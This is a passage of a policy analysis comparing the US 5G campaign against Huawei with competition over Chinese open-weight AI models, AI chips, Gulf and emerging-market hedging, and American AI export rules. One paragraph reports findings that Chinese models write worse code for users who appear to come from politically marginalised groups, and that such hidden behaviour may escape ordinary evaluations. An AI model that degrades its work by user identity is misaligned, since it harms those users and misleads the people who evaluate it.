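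A downloaded model is harder to replace once a company has adapted it. Adapting a model usually means training it further, which changes that model's weights, so the company has to repeat the training on a new model, though it can reuse its training examples and tests. The food delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model within a larger system would take about six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

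A downloaded model also never wears out. Operators eventually have to replace old radios and choose a supplier again, but a company can keep using a model for as long as it likes. Companies usually switch because a better model has come out, which happens every few months. The price gap then matters more than any past investment, because a company that gives up a cheap model pays the difference every time it uses the replacement.

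### "Good enough, cheap enough"

Krejsa and colleagues argue that the United States is about to repeat its 5G failure. In their account, American companies and officials were so confident in their better technology that they neglected cheaper products. Chinese equipment spread because it was "good enough, cheap enough", and Washington's bans came after many countries had installed it. American diplomats then sounded like salespeople and seemed to demand that countries join one bloc or the other. They see the same danger in Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which perform nearly as well as American ones and are free to download.

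They acknowledge that AI differs from 5G in that its inputs are more varied, consumers matter more, and the competition is easier to see. They propose serious investment in affordable open models, including non-American ones such as those from France's Mistral, and help for local firms to adapt models to their own languages and markets. They also want less forceful diplomacy.

The argument is right about price but overstates how closely the outcome would resemble 5G, because a downloaded model, unlike a base station, needs no further support from its developer. Widespread use would still give Chinese developers influence, especially if companies kept upgrading within the same family of models, but the developers might earn nothing from it.

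The United States also starts from a stronger position in AI than it had in 5G. It makes the leading models and designs the leading chips, while China is short of chips and the memory they need. The Horinger data center in China has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach about 141,000 by early 2028 and that its total cost would rise to $13.3 billion.

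The shortage will probably last. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a total gap in computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so Huawei would catch up much more slowly in computing power than in memory.

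The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. It warns that American policy could undo this advantage. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and could help it build competing data centres abroad.

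The chip shortage should therefore stop China from exporting AI data centres as successfully as Huawei exported 5G equipment, at least for a few years. It does much less to stop Chinese models from spreading. Whoever downloads a model provides the computing power to run it, often with American chips, so China can distribute its models worldwide even if it can't run them for every user.

### Chinese models in American companies

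American companies are already using Chinese models this way. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that the models were widely used in the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and almost as good as the best. They also found no American open-weight model that could compete at the same price and performance.

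Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not have appeared in sales figures. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

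The chairmen compare this to Huawei's spread through small American carriers, which kept buying its equipment after the 2012 congressional warning because it was affordable and worked. They predict that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's six months suggests their estimate is too pessimistic for most private companies. It may be more realistic for hospitals, power companies or the armed forces, which would have to recertify their systems, or for organisations that have lost track of which models they use.

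A company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't risk a shutdown, but the model could still behave badly in hidden ways. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss this. Krejsa and colleagues mention findings that Chinese models write worse code when the user appears to be from a politically marginalised group. A company that can't measure this risk will tend to ignore it, as many operators did with Huawei.

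A cheap American alternative would affect the choice of supplier by narrowing the price gap. According to IANS, the chairmen want a nationwide effort to produce American open-weight models.

Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The 5G record suggests that promoting American models would achieve more than warning about Chinese ones. Telecom operators heard warnings about Huawei for years and kept buying from it, and Danish operators switched when they were due to modernise and had a suitable replacement. AI users choose suppliers far more often than telecom operators do, so a competitive American model could win them back within months.

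## Hedging by states courted by both Washington and Beijing

Many governments outside Washington's closest alliances never gave it a clear answer on Huawei. They hedged by keeping ties with both the United States and China so that neither could cut them off or dictate their choices. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia built 5G networks with Huawei equipment despite American objections, then became two of the most eager foreign buyers of American AI chips. Malaysia, India, Brazil and Egypt have also had to deal with both powers on 5G and AI.

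### Where Huawei still leads

Huawei's rank depends on what analysts count. The research firm Omdia ranks suppliers of radio access equipment by revenue, leaving out services. Operators spent about $35 billion on this equipment in 2025, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*, which gives the leading suppliers in each market:

| Market | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
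| World | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |
| World without China | Ericsson | Huawei | Nokia |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |

The Asian ranking almost certainly includes China, because ZTE ranks second there but only fifth in the world outside China, so Huawei's lead in Asia is poor evidence about India or Malaysia. Its lead in the Middle East, Africa and Latin America is more informative. Omdia attributes Huawei's rising world share partly to gains in emerging markets. Tomás reports in *Emerging markets drove global RAN growth in Q1, Omdia says* that in early 2026 Huawei was still first worldwide and Ericsson was still first outside China.

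TelecomLead's *Huawei Achieves 41% Global Telecom Equipment Market Share* reports a much-quoted figure from another firm, Dell'Oro, which put Huawei's share of telecom equipment revenue outside North America at 41 percent in 2025. This figure measures a different market, covering six kinds of equipment, including optical links, routers and home broadband. It also appears to include China, where Huawei sells most, but excludes North America, where Huawei sells almost nothing. If North America made up a quarter of the world market, a supplier with 31 percent worldwide and no sales there would have 41 percent of the rest. When Dell'Oro excludes China instead, the leading vendors' shares are much closer together.

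Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson are the top three suppliers in both Latin America and the Middle East and Africa, but these regional rankings don't prove that individual states hedge. Most countries may buy from all three, or different countries may favour different suppliers.

### Ways to avoid choosing

The simplest hedge is to split the network, with Huawei in one region and Ericsson in another. If sanctions cut off one supplier, the other can expand. Operators also split networks to get better prices, so a mixed network may reflect ordinary purchasing rather than foreign policy. Splitting rarely satisfies Washington, because part of the country still depends on Chinese equipment.

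A government can build a separate network for its ministries, using suppliers that Washington trusts, and let the public network use cheaper equipment. This protects official traffic at a modest cost, but hospitals, banks and everyone else on the public network would still lose service if its supplier shut it down.

Delaying a decision has no downside at first and keeps both offers open. But operators keep installing equipment in the meantime, as happened in Germany, so a long delay tends to favour their existing supplier.

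Some governments use one power's offer to get better terms from the other. This works only if the first power could deliver what it offers and the other wants the sale enough to improve its terms. A government may also exclude Chinese suppliers without announcing a ban, as Japan did. This comes closest to taking a side but leaves room for other business with China.

### The United Arab Emirates

In 2019 the UAE agreed to have Huawei supply its 5G infrastructure and begin building hundreds of towers, according to the Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*. States that host large numbers of American troops tended to restrict Huawei, but the UAE, which hosts thousands, was an exception. At the end of Trump's first term it negotiated a $23 billion arms purchase that included up to 50 F-35 fighter jets. American officials warned that a dense Huawei network near the jets'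 bases could track the aircraft and collect intelligence on them without the UAE's knowledge.

The UAE responded by promising to keep Huawei's 5G technology separate from its military, according to C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance*. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this "an optimistic aspiration" because civilian and military systems overlap. Andreas Krieg of King's College London said that even if the two used different frequencies, their signals would run through the same masts. He was more worried that the complete record crews download of each training flight could end up on servers that Chinese companies had built or could access.

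In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying F-35 jets from the United States. The South China Morning Post's *UAE suspending talks on F-35 jets amid US concerns over China ties* says the sale had already slowed over the UAE's relationship with China, including its use of Huawei. Huawei was one of several obstacles. Emirati officials also objected to technical requirements and to limits on how they could use the aircraft, and American law requires arms sales in the region to preserve Israel's military advantage.

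In the 1990s the UAE bought 30 French Mirage fighters and warned that it would look elsewhere for more if Washington refused its requests for a better F-16. It got a version more advanced than the US Air Force's own. In December 2021, days before a meeting in Washington about the F-35, it announced the purchase of 80 French Rafales. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interpreted this as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions. This time it didn't work, and in September 2024 a senior Emirati official told Reuters that the UAE did not expect to reopen the talks, whoever won the American election.

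Emirati operators went on working with Huawei, but the UAE gave way to the United States over a Chinese facility being built at an Abu Dhabi port. It stopped construction while denying the US claim that the facility was a military base. Abandoning one building site was presumably easier than replacing a mobile network.

No Emirati mobile operator had concluded that 5G required a choice between American and Chinese partners, but G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, reached that conclusion about AI. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that G42 had business ties with Huawei and other Chinese firms. Within weeks, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

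Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The Next Web reports that G42 had first removed Huawei equipment from its operations and that the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Fortune (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment because it pushed Huawei out.

Washington has kept asking G42 for more concessions. The Next Web describes three, each larger than the last, and says that every one "bought a permission rather than a settlement". The latest permission lets G42 and its affiliate Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. They will then have to apply again unless they have become American companies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Bloomberg has reported talks about American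 ownership of G42, which declined to comment.

Krieg nearly predicted this during the F-35 dispute. He expected the Biden administration to rescue the sale with a token concession, perhaps by creating an American "little hub of data companies" in the UAE to compete with Chinese ones. The sale never recovered, but American AI companies came on a much larger scale than he had suggested.

### Saudi Arabia

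Saudi operators bought 5G equipment from Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, and Christie and colleagues put the country in their most open category. President Trump still said in November 2025 that the United States would sell Saudi Arabia F-35s. Either the objection to flying the jets near Huawei networks had weakened considerably, or other considerations outweighed it.

Chinese companies also moved into Saudi AI early. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) reports dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018. Huawei agreed in 2020 to develop AI that processes Arabic writing and speech. Alibaba's cloud business works on smart-city projects, and the facial recognition company SenseTime supplied systems for a festival in Riyadh. Most of the terms are secret. The largest contract with a published value is a SenseTime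 joint venture worth $206 million.

Lee concludes that China's technology business in the region is broader than it is deep. The US government funds her publisher, Alhurra, and has an interest in that conclusion, but a comparison with American deals still supports it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would cost far more than $206 million.

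Saudi Arabia got much less than it wanted. Humain had talked of 600,000 chips over three years, and G42 had sought 100,000 a year, according to Just Security. Both companies had to accept strict security and reporting requirements.

Saudi Arabia thus hedges by running its largest new data centres on American chips while also using Chinese applications and models. The chips give Washington no control over the use of Chinese software. Aramco, the state oil company, installed a DeepSeek model in its main data centre in 2025.

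### Malaysia

In 2021 a Malaysian state-owned company, Digital Nasional Berhad, hired Ericsson to build what was then to be the country's only 5G network, for about 11 billion ringgit ($2.6 billion). Every operator was to rent capacity on it, and the operators disliked depending on a monopoly. In 2023 a new government under Anwar Ibrahim decided to allow a second network, although the American and EU envoys had warned it about giving Huawei a role. The regulator picked the operator U Mobile to build it in November 2024, and U Mobile hired Huawei and ZTE. One of Malaysia's networks now relies on a European supplier and the other on Chinese ones. But the government may have allowed the second network because of the dispute over the monopoly, rather than to balance the two powers.

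On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first outside China to run Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale, with 3,000 of them by 2026. Six days earlier the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. On 20 May Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explanation. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry described the project as private.

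Huawei's Ascend chips seem never to have arrived. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that no one had yet confirmed any exports of them. The year before, Huawei had offered buyers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf a couple of thousand of its second-best processors, because it could not make enough of the best, but had closed no deal.

Malaysia's data centre industry, which has grown quickly in the southern state of Johor, relies on American chips, but some of its largest customers are Chinese, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July 2025 the government began to require permits for sending advanced American AI chips on to other countries, a measure that Washington wanted. Malaysia has kept business from both sides by buying American hardware and renting it to Chinese companies.

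### India and Brazil

India excluded Chinese suppliers from 5G without passing a ban. In June 2020 a border clash with Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers. The following May the government approved 5G trials with Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and an Indian developer, but not Huawei or ZTE. From June 2021 operators could connect new equipment only if it came from what a government official had designated a "trusted source". The rule did not name any company or require operators to remove the Huawei equipment they already had. India had its own quarrel with China, so the exclusion was not a great victory for American diplomacy.

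In AI, India has distinguished between using a Chinese company's product and relying on the company itself. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office devices. Around the same time the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers so that users' data stayed in the country. India could not have used Huawei's radios without relying on Huawei. Most large foreign investment in Indian AI has come from American firms. Google announced $15 billion for a data centre hub in October 2025, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion two months later. India is also hedging against both the United States and China by funding its own models and subsidising computing power, though mostly on American chips.

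The clearest example of a separate government network is Brazil's. In November 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro's government endorsed the principles of Washington's Clean Network. A year later it auctioned 5G frequencies under rules that let operators keep buying from Huawei. Operators had argued that a ban would be expensive, and Brazil had needed Chinese ingredients for its Covid-19 vaccines while it was writing the rules. The auction also required winning bidders to pay for a private network for the federal government, whose corporate governance requirements seemed to rule out Huawei as a supplier. Brazil could therefore tell Washington that official communications would be safe without making its operators drop Huawei.

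Brazil is taking investment from both sides in AI too. In 2024 Microsoft promised 14.7 billion reais ($2.7 billion) for cloud and AI. In December 2025 TikTok announced plans to spend more than 200 billion reais on a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará, although it would use the centre for its own services. According to Stan, Huawei is studying whether to sell Ascend chips in Latin America.

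### Egypt's two offers

Egypt's 5G record is mixed. Telecom Egypt, the state-controlled operator, chose Nokia in 2024 for the first stage of its 5G network, and Huawei opened a cloud centre in Cairo the same year.

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. Stan, citing that report, says Huawei offered to supply 1,408 of its best chips, from the Ascend 950 series, for training models and 600 more for running them, all ready in 12 months. Together they would do the work of only a few hundred top Nvidia processors. According to Kristian Stout's opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026), the plan covered military and surveillance uses and included iFlytek, a Chinese company under American sanctions.

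The State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo on 1 September. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an American consortium of data centre developers, according to Lee. Egypt then announced plans for its first large AI data centre, a $1 billion, 200-megawatt project that would use Nvidia technology (AFP, carried by the Cyprus News Agency in *Η Αίγυπτος θα κατασκευάσει κέντρο δεδομένων ΤΝ αξίας $1 δις*, 2026).

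Egypt has not said publicly that it turned Huawei down, so it is not clear that Washington won. The projects also differ so much in size that Egypt could accept both. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, Huawei's proposal would use about 4 megawatts. At the same rate, 200 megawatts would support some 100,000 chips, and $1 billion would provide only $10,000 per chip, far less than Nvidia's best chips cost. The announced capacity is therefore probably a long-term target. Tanner reports in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* that three companies have agreed on an Nvidia-powered centre, which may be part of the same plan.

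A Chinese offer equivalent to a few hundred Nvidia processors was enough to get the State Department to organise a competing one, so Egypt has already gained from the bid, whatever it decides. Stout says that American chip companies had treated Egypt as a minor market, and since 2023 they had needed a licence to sell it advanced chips.

### Did 5G choices predict AI choices?

A forecaster who knew only which 5G suppliers these six states used would have done badly at predicting which AI chips they would buy.

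| State | 5G suppliers | AI chips and data centres | Chinese AI still in use or on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Huawei prominent | American; G42 dropped Chinese hardware | Cloud and research partnerships |
| Saudi Arabia | Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia | American | Smart-city systems, DeepSeek |
| Malaysia | Ericsson, then Huawei and ZTE | American; Ascend plan withdrawn | Chinese data centre customers |
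| India | No Chinese suppliers for new networks | American | DeepSeek on Indian servers (announced) |
| Brazil | Huawei allowed, except for government | Mostly American | TikTok data centre (planned) |
| Egypt | Nokia, with Huawei active in cloud | Nvidia project announced | Huawei bid not publicly settled |

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are the clearest cases in which a state's 5G choices did not predict its AI choices. Both used Huawei freely in 5G and then chose American AI chips. India is the one consistent case, because it kept Chinese hardware out of both 5G and AI.

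The products on offer had changed more than the governments had. Huawei could offer these states a complete 5G network on easy terms, but it has not been able to sell them many AI chips. The 5G record was a better guide where these states still had a real choice. In cloud services, models and applications, they kept a Chinese option, much as they had kept Huawei in their mobile networks. Six well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, and journalists write more about states that appear to waver than about those that quietly pick a side.

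*The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), a CNN analysis in Egypt Independent, quotes Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project, a research organisation. He expects Chinese AI to spread through the telecom, cloud and hardware businesses that Chinese companies already have in emerging markets, and thinks Huawei and ZTE could earn more from supporting DeepSeek's models than DeepSeek does. The article also says that Chinese models' share on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models, rose from under 15 percent to over 54 percent in a year. This is weak evidence about ministries and phone companies, because OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around.

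Governments have also begun to join rival AI groups. More than two dozen countries and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to rely less on China for AI supplies. Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 and recruited 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Membership in either group is weak evidence of what a country will buy, since members of the Clean Network often kept their Huawei equipment.

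### How much leverage scarce chips give Washington

Washington could put more pressure on the UAE over AI than over 5G. To get Huawei out of Emirati mobile networks, it had to use the sale of fighter jets as leverage, and the UAE could partly replace those with French ones. With AI, Washington could withhold the chips G42 needed, and no other country made enough of them. It authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia chips, with roughly a hundred times the computing power that Huawei offered Egypt. G42 accepted outside audits and removed equipment it already owned, which went well beyond what most European governments asked of their operators.

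This leverage depends on the size of the customer's plans. G42 and Humain want to be among the world's large AI companies, and Huawei cannot supply what that requires. A government that needs a few hundred processors for its ministries can get by with Ascend chips if Huawei delivers them. Washington may therefore have the least influence over smaller and poorer buyers, among whom Huawei's 5G business was already strong.

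The Gulf states have leverage because they can pay for data centres that American companies want to build. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department authorised the sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises. It also notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. This timing doesn't prove that the stake led to the approvals, but it makes it harder to present them as purely a test of whether the UAE had distanced itself from China.

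Stout argues that export controls are eroding the American advantage. He says slow licensing makes foreign customers look for other suppliers, and even a small first sale gives Huawei trained workers, maintenance contracts and political contacts that make the next sale easier. Huawei grew in telecoms in roughly this way. But by September 2026 it had been trying to sell Ascend chips abroad for more than a year without completing a deal. Stout's argument will become stronger if Huawei can make more chips.

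### The case for hedging and the American objection

For most of these governments, choosing one side would be expensive. The Washington Institute cites an estimate that a Chinese tourism boycott cost South Korea $5.1 billion after it accepted an American missile defence system in 2017. An even larger share of the UAE's economy is tied to trade with China. The Economist estimated in 2019 that about two-thirds of Chinese exports to Europe, Africa and the Middle East passed through the UAE.

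American policy also changes. The first Trump administration agreed to sell the UAE the F-35, the Biden administration put the deal under review, and the two sides then argued over conditions until the UAE withdrew. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, but the permission it holds still expires in 2027. A government in that position has good reason to want another supplier, even an inferior one. The Washington Institute thought the Emiratis probably saw China as insurance in case the United States reduced its role in the region. Hedging also brings better offers, as it recently did for Egypt.

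The American objection is that hedging also puts the United States at risk. If Huawei's masts can track an F-35 in the UAE, they reveal something about every F-35, including American ones. Advanced chips and software can likewise help China's military if a partner passes them on. According to Middle East Eye's summary of an October 2025 Financial Times report, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. Both companies deny it. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee uses the allegation to criticise the Trump administration's generosity to the UAE.

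If the report is true, it is the best evidence for the American position, because it describes actual harm, whereas the 5G warnings concerned possible harm. The intelligence, however, dates from before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers and before Microsoft had any right to audit the company. It shows the danger of a partner that works closely with both sides without oversight from either, but it is much weaker evidence about a partner under inspection.

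The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a state can keep its Chinese and American technology apart, and whether Washington can check that it does. In 5G, the UAE offered only assurances, and American experts didn't believe the separation would hold. In AI, it accepted audits by an American company. Such checks make hedging safer for the United States, but they reduce the independence the hedging state was trying to protect.

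## American AI export policy, from country tiers to export packages

Washington had little to offer governments that sided with it in the 5G campaign, but in AI it has chips that almost everyone wants. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, and then set up a programme to promote bundles of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers.

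### Three groups of countries

The Commerce Department published the diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe it as a compromise between three goals: keeping control of powerful AI, selling American products, and gaining leverage over swing states. It divided the world into three groups:

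- **Close allies:** Companies in 18 places could import as many AI chips as they liked. These were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.
- **The middle group:** Most other countries faced limits, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE.
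- **Countries under an American arms embargo:** The department would normally refuse licences for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few others.

Buyers in the middle group could get chips in four ways. The limits are measured in Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time. They come from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and from Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

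| Route into a middle-group country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | About 1,700 per company per year |
| Country allocation for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000, or double that with a government agreement |
| A local company that passed American vetting | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| A vetted American cloud company | 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country |

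American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and the close allies combined.

The country allocation was a fixed amount of computing power, so it covered fewer chips as they became more powerful. An allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s, which together provide the same computing power. CSIS presents this as a shrinking cap, although only the number of chips falls. A middle-group country would have fallen behind only relative to the allies, which could keep buying.

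CSIS says the aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at models trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The country allocation alone would not have done that. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run typically gets about 40 percent of that. A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into one data centre could have performed about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and trained such a model in 5 million seconds, or 58 days. The limit would have mattered more for later models, and for countries that wanted to run AI services for millions of users at the same time.

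The rule also covered the unpublished weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies could not store these weights in embargoed countries and could export them only to organisations headquartered in the close allies, under strict cybersecurity standards. Open weights were exempt because licensing cannot control the export of files that anyone can already download. CSIS warned that the exemption would push middle-group countries towards open models, many of them Chinese.

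### Objections from the middle group

The rule put Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the same group as Yemen, although all four had strongly supported American security policy, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. Greece and Portugal, both members of NATO, were also in that group. India and Israel complained about the rule.

CSIS infers that being an ally was not enough, and that the United States also wanted partners whose export controls could stop chips reaching China. That was a reasonable test for a rule against smuggling, but it took little account of what governments had done about Huawei. Poland, which had signed a 5G declaration with Washington in 2019, was in the middle group, while Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain were in the top group even though they still had Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. A government that had sided with Washington on 5G could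 conclude that it had gained nothing by doing so.

The rule would have helped parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, which had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023, by letting them buy small quantities without one. Malaysia stood to lose the most, because developers expected its data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027.

Some people defended the limits by pointing out that few middle-group countries would ever build leading AI systems. CSIS replied that telling a country it is unlikely to succeed is very different from forbidding it to try. It expected middle-group countries to try to join the top group, but warned that some might choose a "Third Way" and together build a less advanced AI stack of their own. The rule never took effect, so these predictions were never tested. India's subsidies for its own models look a little like the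 start of such an effort, though they mostly pay for computing on American chips.

### The repeal and what replaced the tiers

American companies also objected. Oracle had planned a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia that would probably have broken the 7 percent limit, and one of its executives published a series of increasingly critical blog posts about the rule. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced the repeal in May 2025, it said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the many countries treated as second-tier.

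Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had argued days earlier for repairing the tiers instead. They wanted to move Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and the whole EU into the top group, give India a higher limit, and tell other countries they could move up. They also wanted to cut the number of chips a company could order without a licence from 1,700 to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and order the maximum through each.

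They warned that Washington would not have enough staff if it instead negotiated a separate deal with each country. They also expected new controls on Southeast Asian countries to move smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and lead to another round of controls.

The second warning has held up fairly well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on, and it allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries. The United States therefore has a middle group again, though a much smaller one.

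The same document formally rescinded the diffusion rule and stated that the government had never enforced it. The rule had remained in the regulations for 18 months while officials promised not to enforce it.

### Executive Order 14320

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to promote exports of the American AI stack. The order required the Commerce Department to invite consortia of companies to propose complete export packages. According to the department's Federal Register notice, each consortium submitting a proposal had to name its target countries, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal help it wanted, and comply with export controls.

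The department asked for public comments in October 2025 and accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. A later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, so the American AI Exports Program is now the American SI Exports Program.

The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers a full AI stack without having a particular buyer in mind. An American company has to lead it, and it has to cover five layers:

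| Layer | Who may supply it |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, storage, cloud and networking | At least 51 percent American content expected, by value |
| Data pipelines and labelling | Any company outside the countries of concern |
| Models | A developer at least 51 percent American-owned, with an exception for open-weight models |
| Security | Any company outside the countries of concern |
| Applications | Any company outside the countries of concern |

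"Countries of concern" is a legal category that includes China. No company based in or controlled from such a country may be a member, subcontractor or local partner. A package may not include a Chinese open-weight model even if an American company runs it, so a package could not use Qwen the way Airbnb does in the United States.

The 51 percent hardware requirement is less strict than it appears. The notice counts value from manufacturing in the United States, which could make the threshold hard to meet because Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's best chips. But cloud services count in the same layer, and the department can still approve a package that falls short.

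Foreign companies can freely supply the data, security and application layers, but their role in chips and models is much smaller. In exceptional cases the department can accept a foreign "National Champion" as the main hardware supplier or the model developer, but only in a package for that company's home country. If the department agreed, a consortium could therefore offer a closed model from France's Mistral to French buyers, but not to Brazilian ones. It could offer one of Mistral's open-weight models anywhere, as long as an American-owned company deployed and supported it.

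A designated package goes on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. It may also get help with meetings, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The notice guarantees none of these, and states that designation does not promise a licence, financing or a sale.

### From 78 applications to 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as the department had expected, according to the IANS report *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), which also says that officials were worried about having too few staff for their growing commercial work. Applicants did not need to have buyers, so the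 high number of applications is not evidence of demand from buyers.

The department planned to check each proposal within 14 working days and decide within another 60 days, so companies that applied on the last day would have had answers by about 19 September. It did not name the first 33 packages until 16 November. Requests for missing information may explain some of the delay, but the staffing problem probably contributed too.

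One package comes from Salesforce, an American business software company. Stan reports that the package runs on Salesforce's cloud architecture, manages data with Salesforce's subsidiary Informatica, and combines Salesforce's models with models from other companies. Salesforce said that governments in more than 30 countries already used its technology.

A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. It is for "on-demand" consortia, which form in response to a specific export opportunity. The U.S. Department of Commerce explains on the programme's website that these consortia need to cover only the layers that the deal requires. This suits how governments usually buy technology. Egypt, for example, was looking for data centres in 2026, while a ministry that already has computing power may want only a model and someone to install it.

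### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a separate initiative, Pax Silica, to secure the supplies needed to make AI. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the early signatories, and many more governments have joined since. In August 2026 the department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

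Pax Silica resembles the Clean Network in relying on declarations, but many of its members already want what they are pledging to do. A country that makes chip-manufacturing equipment or mines rare minerals gains customers from closer trade with the United States, whereas Clean Network members were promising to give up a cheap supplier. Pax Silica also gives allies a role as suppliers, and the United States needs them in that role. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out in 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands could slow American controls on China by refusing to restrict their own chip-making equipment.

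Joining does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore was an early signatory, and 11 months later Washington added it to the list of countries that need licences.

### How the designs compare with the 5G campaign

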